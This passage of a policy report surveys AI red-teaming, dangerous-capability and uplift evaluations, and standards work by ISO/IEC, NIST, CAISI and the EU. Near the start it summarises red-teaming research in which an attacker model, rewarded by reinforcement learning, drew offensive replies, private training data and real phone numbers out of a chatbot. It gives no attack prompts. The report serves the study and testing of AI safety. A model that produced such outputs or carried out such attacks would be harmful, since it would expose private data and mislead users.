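A red team can test a system without a mathematical description of it. Security specialists had used red teams for decades before researchers adapted the method to language models on a large scale in two 2022 papers.

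In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the attacker's role. They used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to detect offensive replies. Their methods for writing the questions ranged from simple prompting to reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacking model when the chatbot failed. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies, and also got the chatbot to reveal private training data and give out real phone numbers as its own contact details.

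For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had crowdworkers attack language models of three sizes and four types, and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. The researchers described their instructions and statistics in detail because they hoped the field would develop shared norms and technical standards for red-teaming.

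Their work also suggests why such a standard would be difficult to write. Reviewers who read the transcripts often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Automated attacks are easier to repeat, but they find only the failures that their classifier can recognise. If two laboratories report different failure rates, the models may differ, or the red teams may only have differed in skill, time and targets.

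### The ISO/IEC 42119 series and its two red-teaming parts

SC 42 is writing ISO/IEC 42119, its series on testing AI, together with SC 7, the subcommittee for software engineering. The series adapts ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing. The four parts below are technical specifications.

| Part | Subject | Proposer | Latest known stage | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | ETRI, South Korea | Published | Published 3 November 2025 |
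| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Not public | Draft registered for approval, February 2026 | None announced |
| 7 | Red-teaming | ETRI, South Korea | Approved work item, August 2026 | December 2027 |
| 8 | Generative AI that turns text into text | Singapore | Approved work item, June 2026 | None announced |

ETRI, a South Korean research institute for electronics and telecommunications, proposed Part 2 and says it took five years. Part 2 adds two stages to ordinary software testing, one for data quality and one for the trained model. It also covers tests for bias, drift, and adversarial examples like those Szegedy and colleagues discovered. Jeon Jong Hong of ETRI edited it with Stuart Reid of STA Testing Consulting, a company that began as an ETRI startup. Part 3 includes formal methods, so the robustness research is relevant to this series too.

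Part 7 will give guidance on red-teaming any type of AI system. According to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, a catalogue page from Serbia's national body, it covers terminology, choosing objectives and lines of attack, planning and carrying out an assessment, and reporting the findings. Jeon is again the editor. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* reports that ETRI has formed a consortium on red-teaming standards with Korean companies, including Naver and LG AI Research, and is developing a version for healthcare with a Seoul hospital.

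ISO registered the project on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it as an approved work item, the stage before a committee draft. If Part 7 meets its target of December 2027, it will appear more than five years after the two papers on language models.

Part 8 covers chatbots, summarising tools, code generators and other systems that produce text from a text prompt. Singapore proposed it, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The two agencies say it builds on testing tools that Singapore had already developed. The project began on 12 September 2025. If it takes the full 36 months that ISO now allows before final approval, it will reach that stage in September 2028.

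*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, a proposal published by BSI, Britain's national standards body, combines red-teaming with benchmarks. It limits red-teaming to attacks through prompts, leaving out data poisoning and model inversion, on the grounds that governments and companies mostly use prompts today. Its example risks include false statements, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data. None of them concerns help with weapons or cyberattacks, the focus of dangerous-capability evaluations.

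Part 8 is supposed to build on Part 7, which is unfinished. If the committee working on Part 7 changes its terminology or procedure, the experts on Part 8 will have to adopt the change or explain the difference. The two parts already use "red-teaming" differently, since in Part 7 it can include any line of attack.

Singapore expects the standard to make results more reproducible and easier to compare, but the proposal excludes quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. Suppose a chatbot reveals personal data in response to one attack in 1,000. A laboratory that tries 100 attacks has about a 90% chance of seeing no leak, while one that tries 10,000 will almost certainly find one. If both could conform to the standard, "no leaks found" would be much weaker evidence in the first laboratory's report than in the second's.

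The committee could fix much of this without choosing a number, by requiring the number of attempts and a confidence interval, as a strict documentation profile does. But the interval is only meaningful if the attacks are a random sample of the ones that matter. Red teams rarely sample at random, so the committee would also have to ask how they chose their attacks.

### NIST's outline for a testing standard

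NIST's second zero draft covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST released an outline on 29 July 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025).

The four terms are easy to confuse, and much of the outline tries to separate them:

- Evaluation is the general term for finding out how far something meets defined criteria, using a documented method.
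- Verification checks whether a system meets the specification its developer worked from.
- Validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular user or use.
- Testing is one method of evaluation, which measures defined characteristics by a strict and repeatable procedure.

The benefits agency that wanted no leaks in 1,000 attempts could verify that a model met this limit. The model might still fail validation if staff found that it missed relevant documents in claimants' files. The 1,000 attempts would count as a test if another team could repeat them. A red team that improvised for a week would be evaluating the model but, under NIST's definition, probably not testing it. However, SC 42 has put red-teaming in a series called "Testing of AI". NIST notes that people in AI already use the term inconsistently, and in ways that conflict with its use in other fields.

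The outline is mainly meant to help an organisation choose its own approach. The organisation would set objectives, make them measurable, and then select methods that suit its budget and technical limits. In NIST's example of how this can go wrong, a company wants to know whether its system is secure but tests only the model, so it misses weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure. The outline is broader here than NIST's documentation draft, which excludes everything around the model.

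NIST put specific methods in an appendix, which it expects to be incomplete, because the field is changing too quickly to standardise them. This seems inconsistent with its 2026 ranking of topics, which listed test methods and metrics as ready for a standard. The reason may be partly that some methods are more mature than others. The outline describes methods for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, as relatively well established. Tests of how a system behaves in actual use are much less settled.

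A framework that doesn't specify test methods can still improve test reports. NIST wants evaluators to state what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, why they made their main choices, and how the results might change over time. A customer could use this information to reject a weak test, even if the test met the standard.

### Which parts of a test can last

SC 42 and NIST have concentrated on the parts of a test that change slowly. Whatever model they examine, testers will need terms for the attack, the failure and the test subject. They will also need to decide in advance what they are looking for, and to record what they did. A text on these matters can still be useful after a committee has spent three years on it, although the mistakes in ISO/IEC 24029-2 suggest that even definitions need careful checking.

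Published attacks become outdated quickly, because developers can train their models to resist them. NIST has revised its taxonomy of attacks about once a year. Test datasets can also become less reliable once published, because their questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well more from memory than from ability.

Thresholds depend on both the technology and the use. A rate of one harmful answer in 1,000 might be tolerable for a tool that ten people use under supervision, but unacceptable for one that answers a million questions a day, because it would produce 1,000 harmful answers daily.

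A standard can also become outdated when people start using a different kind of system. A proof of local robustness is as valid now as it was in 2013, but it does not cover the way most people use AI today. Part 8 could have the same problem. By the time SC 42 finishes a specification for text-to-text systems, many customers may want to test agents that send payments or change files. These agents' worst failures are actions, which a tester who only reads the replies could miss.

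Committees could keep a standard current by requiring testers to include attacks published in the previous six months and to name their sources. The tests would then keep changing without any revision to the standard. ISO's rules also allow undated references, which always point to the latest edition of another document. If a standard cited a list of attacks this way, testers would have to use the newest version without another ballot. But NIST's outline limits binding references to existing ISO documents, so a list maintained by a faster institution could appear only as background reading, which a laboratory could ignore.

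Reporting rules may do the most for safety in the meantime. A laboratory could meet every procedural requirement while running attacks from three years ago. If it had to publish the dates and sources of those attacks, a buyer could see that the test was out of date and ask for another one.

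## Dangerous-capability evaluations: guidelines outside the standards bodies

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone carry out a serious attack, such as making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into computer networks. The proposal for SC 42's specification on testing chatbots includes no example of such an evaluation. AI developers and government institutes run most of these evaluations and write their own guidelines and policies for them. In the United States, CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have drafted guidelines on managing misuse, running benchmarks and measuring uplift.

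### How an uplift study works

Benchmarks are the cheapest way to look for a dangerous capability. A tester might ask a model hundreds of virology questions and count the correct answers. The score measures how well the model answers questions, but not how much it would help a beginner, who may not know what to ask, may miss the model's mistakes or may lack the manual skill to follow its advice.

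An uplift study measures how much the model helps people do a task. Researchers give two groups the same task and let only one use the model. The difference in their results is the uplift. The other group can usually search the internet, because the researchers want to know what the model adds to information that is already available. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone and 15% succeed when they also have the model, the model made success 1.5 times as likely.

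### A randomised trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work similar to building a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory.

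Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The model group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups.

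The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The difference was not significant, but with only nine successes the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models making success about a quarter as likely or more than two and a half times as likely.

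Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed the step. They also combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

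Participants' experience suggests why the models' help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. Over time, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

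The trial's biggest weakness is its small size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

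The trial also differed from a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, all of which would make an attacker's task harder. But an attacker might have more training, more time or better software, and models have improved since mid-2025. The researchers caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

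Two of the funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

### CAISI's guidelines

| Guideline | Subject | Drafts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Managing misuse risk | July 2024 and January 2025 | No known final version |
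| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark evaluations | January 2026 | No known final version |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Evaluating uplift | November 2026 | Open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of AI 800-1. It is mainly for companies that develop models someone could use to cause serious public harm. The institute recommends that they:

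- identify how people might misuse a model;
- plan how to manage the risk;
- protect the model from unauthorised access;
- measure the risk;
- reduce it before release;
- monitor and respond to misuse;
- disclose how they do all this.

The guideline concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do. A model that repeats a textbook may give alarming answers but add very little marginal risk. An uplift study with a comparison group that uses the internet can measure part of this risk, but not how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would cause.

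The institute drew its evidence from existing methods of measuring misuse and from comments by outside experts. More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. The institute also warned that low-cost early benchmarks could suggest a danger that disappears under more realistic testing. Hong and colleagues later found this kind of gap in biology, where models scored well on benchmarks but gave novices only modest help.

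The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) thought the first draft called for more than anyone could measure. SIIA wanted the institute to label a practice "aspirational" where there was no technical guidance on how to carry it out. The institute partly met this request in the second draft by acknowledging in a footnote that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science.

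The draft was based partly on the same executive order as the generative AI profile. That order was revoked the same month, and the institute became CAISI that June, which probably helps explain why no final version seems to have followed.

AI 800-2 is narrower and more technical. It covers benchmarks that a computer runs and scores, with practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI based the draft on its experience testing frontier models with US developers and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory jointly produced AI 800-3, a companion publication on statistical methods, as NIST's *New Report* notes.

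Researchers could comment by email, as with the zero drafts. For example, a group of researchers used Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) to submit their recent findings on the reliability of AI agents. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments it received.

The uplift guideline, SP 2400-801, came out nine months after Hong and colleagues' paper. For their trial, they had to decide who counted as a novice, how much training to give, whether to switch off the models' safeguards and what counted as success. They lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial had ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group. Another team could reasonably have made different choices and reported a different uplift for the same models. Shared practices would make such studies easier to compare.

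### Why the guidelines have not become proposals for standards

Nobody appears to have proposed any of the three guidelines to a standards body. NIST presented AI 800-2 as a set of voluntary practices and did not name a committee to take it over. By contrast, NIST designed its outline for a standard on general AI testing to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further NIST draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. NIST is therefore working on several overlapping texts about evaluation, and the ones closest to dangerous capabilities have no clear route to becoming ISO standards.

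NIST has not explained why, but secrecy may be the reason. The AI Safety Institute noted that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and a committee with members from dozens of countries could hardly discuss classified tests. But much of the method is not secret. Hong and colleagues published their design and results after experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had assessed the risks of doing so. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks that came out of a partnership with CAISI. A standard could specify how to choose a comparison group and report uncertainty, and leave the hazardous questions to a government laboratory.

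CAISI's private agreements with developers may also reduce the demand for a standard. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI can settle its methods directly with each company, while most committee experts cannot see the models or repeat the tests. But CAISI still turned its experience into public guidance in AI 800-2, so the agreements cannot fully explain why it has not proposed a standard.

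The evidence that the measurements are immature is stronger. When NIST released AI 800-2, it described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asked commenters which of the draft's practices were already established. Predictions about uplift have also been poor. Subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group in Hong and colleagues' study to complete the central tasks, and they were wrong about both the difficulty of the tasks and the effect of the models.

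The immaturity of dangerous-capability evaluations is a good reason not to set a binding limit on uplift, but SC 42 could still publish a technical report without requirements.

A shortage of experts may be preventing even a technical report. The AI Safety Institute warned that model developers might lack the specialists to assess some misuse risks, and standards committees probably have fewer. The government institutes are not large either. The US one had around a dozen staff and $10 million in 2024, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). If one of its specialists spent several years taking a text through ISO's ballots, the institute would have noticeably less time to test new models.

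No public figures show how many committee experts know about weapons or cyberattacks, so this explanation is hard to confirm. But together with immature measurement, it seems more convincing than secrecy, because both problems would affect even a completely unclassified method.

### Frontier safety frameworks compared with risk standards

Companies have published their own policies on dangerous capabilities without waiting for a standard. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, cover which capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework, for example, has "high" and "critical" capability levels. Governments and companies recognised the importance of such frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

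*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. It also uses ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in standards, and ISO 14971, on medical devices. It does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because that standard covers an organisation's management more broadly. The project was based at the University of Oxford, with contributors from organisations including the Standards Council of Canada and MLCommons.

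The frameworks and the standards have a similar basic structure. Under both, a company makes particular people responsible for risk, compares its findings with criteria it has set, and uses the result to choose safeguards. Both also provide for communication with outsiders and later revisions. They differ, however, at each stage of the process.

| Stage | Often missing from company frameworks | Often missing from the standards |
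|---|---|---|
| Management system | A commitment to enough staff and money | Incident reporting and testing by outsiders |
| Risk criteria | Reasons for the thresholds | Thresholds for particular AI capabilities |
| Identifying risks | A systematic search beyond a preset list | A list of risks specific to frontier AI |
| Analysing risks | A way to turn test results into a level of risk | Early warning signs that trigger deeper tests |
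| Evaluating risks | Details of how the company reaches a decision | Set consequences, such as not releasing a model |
| Reducing risks | A plan for applying the safeguards | Safeguards specific to AI, such as misuse filters |

The researchers' most important criticism is that companies rarely connect their capability thresholds to risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation, by contrast, limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. AI companies usually describe a scenario they want to avoid without estimating its probability, so readers cannot tell whether a company's thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons represent about the same risk, or whether two companies' thresholds are equally strict.

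Suppose a government expected 20 groups to attempt a type of attack over a decade, each with a 1% chance of success. It would expect 0.2 successful attacks. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely, the figure would rise to 0.28, and at 2.62 times it would be about 0.52. If the model also encouraged another 20 groups to try, both figures would double. An uplift study helps estimate only how much the model changes the chance of success. The company or regulator would still need to estimate the number of attackers and the harm from a successful attack, then decide how much extra risk to accept.

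Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI keep the frameworks' specific triggers and safeguards but add risk-management practices. Companies would justify their thresholds, explain how test results relate to the likelihood and severity of harm, and combine model tests with other methods. They would decide beforehand which results would lead them to strengthen safeguards, stop development or withhold a model. They would assess the risk before and after applying safeguards, and explain how they weigh the remaining risk. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend protected channels for staff to report problems and clear rules on when to involve outside experts.

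With these recommendations, the auditor in the earlier ISO/IEC 42001 example could have asked why the developer chose a limit of one successful cyberattack in ten and what level of risk that represented. But the aviation comparison can create false hopes of precision, because aircraft have flown for many billions of hours and nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. A standard might do better to require a written argument that states its uncertainties than to require a number.

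Ziosi and colleagues' comparison is limited to public documents, and they acknowledge that companies may do some of the missing work internally. The comparison covers only five frameworks, chosen because they were among the oldest and best established. It also does not test whether a company that followed the standards more closely would release safer models.

### Fort's proposal and what followed

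Fort (2024) proposed in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the new government institutes feed their knowledge into formal standards. The institutes employ technical experts, already cooperate internationally and can bring a country's companies and researchers together. Unlike ISO and IEC, they are public bodies and do not depend on selling standards for income. Fort also criticised SC 42's process as slow and reactive, because the committee works on whatever its members propose.

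The proposal has three possible groupings, which could operate side by side:

| Grouping | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
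| A global group like SC 42's membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

These ratings are judgements, but they show the main difficulty. A small group of like-minded countries could agree on thresholds sooner, but countries outside it would have less reason to accept the result. The low rating for expertise in the global group also fits the idea that committees have too few specialists in dangerous capabilities. Araujo and colleagues note that some critics think the institutes' standards work duplicates that of existing standards bodies, and worry that close relations with industry could affect the institutes' impartiality.

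Governments have since built something close to the first grouping. In November 2024 they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are Kenya and nine of the eleven Seoul signatories. The other two, Germany and Italy, take part only through the European Union, and China is not a member. The group has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and refocused on the science of evaluation.

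*Best Practice* (2026), released in July, is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide to automated evaluations for testers who are independent of the developer. It builds largely on AI 800-2, so a US draft influenced an international text within six months and without a ballot. Its advice includes checking that a benchmark measures the intended ability, comparing automatic scores with human judgement, and adjusting prompts so that the test does not underestimate the model.

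The network's guide does not cover uplift studies, red-teaming or most of the special problems of testing AI agents. For uplift studies, it refers readers to suggestions from RAND, a US research organisation. It also does not explain how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. The guide can help a tester run an existing benchmark on dangerous knowledge, but it does not set the kind of threshold Fort hoped such a group could agree on.

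Singapore's proposal to SC 42 on testing chatbots comes closer to Fort's idea of bringing government testing experience to a formal standards committee. No government seems to have made a similar proposal for testing dangerous capabilities.

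## The EU AI Act: harmonised standards and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets general requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to other documents. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC provide that detail in harmonised standards. For general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, a group of independent experts wrote a code of practice in just over nine months. The first harmonised standard took effect in October 2026, 41 months after the European Commission requested it.

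### Presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission requests a standard, the standards bodies write it, and the Commission checks the result. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The Commission explained this "presumption of conformity" in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

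The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can follow the harmonised standard on quality management and be presumed to comply, so a regulator who doubts the company's system has to show what is wrong with it. The company may ignore the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance another way. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law, which shows what the presumption covers.

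The presumption of conformity gives privately written standards unusual legal weight. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest can require access to them. The European Parliament and national governments can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

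CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21, their joint committee for AI, in June 2021. It could save work by adopting texts from SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, and has adopted several. AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* lists two of them, ISO/IEC 23053, which describes systems that use machine learning, and a technical report on bias. An adopted text becomes a European document, but it brings the presumption of conformity only if it is cited in the Official Journal.

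The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, was unsuitable for the Act's rule on quality management because its concept of risk and its overall purpose differed too much from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, including uncertainty about the company's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore weigh harm to people against its business aims.

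Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and the standard should cover the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. This suggests a wider problem with standards like ISO/IEC 42001, much of which concerns the company.

JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286, to cover the Act's requirements on quality management. It also put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption as a European standard, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Europe now has two management standards for AI, and a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still has to do more to meet the Act's requirements.

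The committee was similarly cautious about risk management. In September 2024 ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, including one on risk. JTC 21 let ISO and IEC lead on narrower technical subjects, such as logging (the automatic recording of what a system does), evaluating language processing, and statistical tests of neural network robustness. SC 42's work seems easier to reuse for measuring or recording something than for deciding whose risks count.

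### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request for the standards in May 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, and wanted them by April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

JTC 21 missed the April deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but the committee missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The extension was unrealistic because no draft from the request had yet reached public enquiry.

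The Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21's experts were under strain, and ETUC reported that the committee published advice in March 2025 on managing stress from heavy workloads. The subject matter was also contentious. By the end of 2025, the drafters of the risk management standard were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in their text. The cybersecurity group had to rewrite its draft after the Commission found that it fell short of what a harmonised standard needs.

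### The exceptional measures of October 2025

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the main changes:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts.
- The working groups would receive these drafts for information and final comments, and the drafts would then go to the normal public enquiry.
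- If the enquiry vote was positive, the standard would skip the formal vote that usually follows.
- In that case, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

Skipping the formal vote has a precedent, because ISO also allows it after a unanimous enquiry. Postponing the comments is riskier. If a researcher points out during the enquiry that a robustness test measures the wrong thing, the committee could still publish the test and correct it years later. In the meantime, companies could use the flawed test to claim the presumption of conformity. The Commission planned to reduce this risk by assessing each draft before the enquiry, but its officials might miss the mistake.

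CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Only EN 18286 is known to have met that target. Its public enquiry closed in January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October.

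The table combines the stage records of individual drafts with Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from a Luxembourg government website. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Submitted for enquiry, May 2026 |
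| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted for enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
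| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

Some of these may have advanced since July, but in late October the European Parliament's researchers still described everything except EN 18286 as under development. In December 2025 the committee expected to send a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to enquiry in January. It later split the draft into three, and the logging part went to enquiry four months late. A draft on accuracy and robustness, due for enquiry in February 2026, does not appear under that title in Luxembourg's July list of major projects.

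iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. If the Commission then took three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies would have about three more months before the Act's high-risk rules begin to apply.

### How the delay changed the law

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link their start to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and adopted them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

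| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product safety laws, such as those for medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It postponed obligations in the AI Act by 12 to 16 months. Its preamble attributes this partly to late standards, for which a private committee had missed its deadlines, and partly to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

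The Commission's proposal would have made the start of the rules depend on the standards, giving a company that disliked the rules a reason to slow down the committee. With fixed dates, the rules will apply even if the standards are late, unless lawmakers postpone them again.

The effect will last much longer than 16 months for some systems. The high-risk rules generally do not cover a system already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting those rules. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

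Under the Act, the Commission can instead write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### How independent experts wrote the code of practice

The Act called for a code of practice for general-purpose models by 2 May 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety, chaired the group on technical measures against risk. Marta Ziosi, who led the comparison of company safety frameworks with risk management standards, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment.

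Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. They collected written comments and held meetings between drafts, and AI developers had separate workshops with them. The chairs decided which comments to accept, and nobody voted on the text. They published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply.

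This gave safety researchers a much more direct role than they have in SC 42. The code's chairs could put a research finding straight into the next draft, subject to the Act, the Commission's review and the need to get companies to sign.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

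Signatories must write a frontier safety framework, which several developers had already done voluntarily. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

For each risk, the developer defines measurable levels, decides in advance which it will accept, and tests the model with a safety margin. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model. Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model too, with some exceptions, such as when the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

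The chapter also requires developers to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this commitment, which covers overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. The people responsible must get enough staff, money, information and computing power, a commitment often missing from company frameworks. The code's fast drafting left some of the work for later. The Commission published this legal analysis of a single commitment 15 months after the code came out, partly because companies needed clarification.

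Under the code, the frontier developer in the earlier cyberattack example would have to justify to the AI Office its limit of one success in ten, and the office could ask for more evidence. But the code does not set the limit, so another developer could still choose a different one.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code of practice by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they comply.

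### The two routes compared

| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 41 months from request to first citation | Just over nine months from opening meeting to final text |
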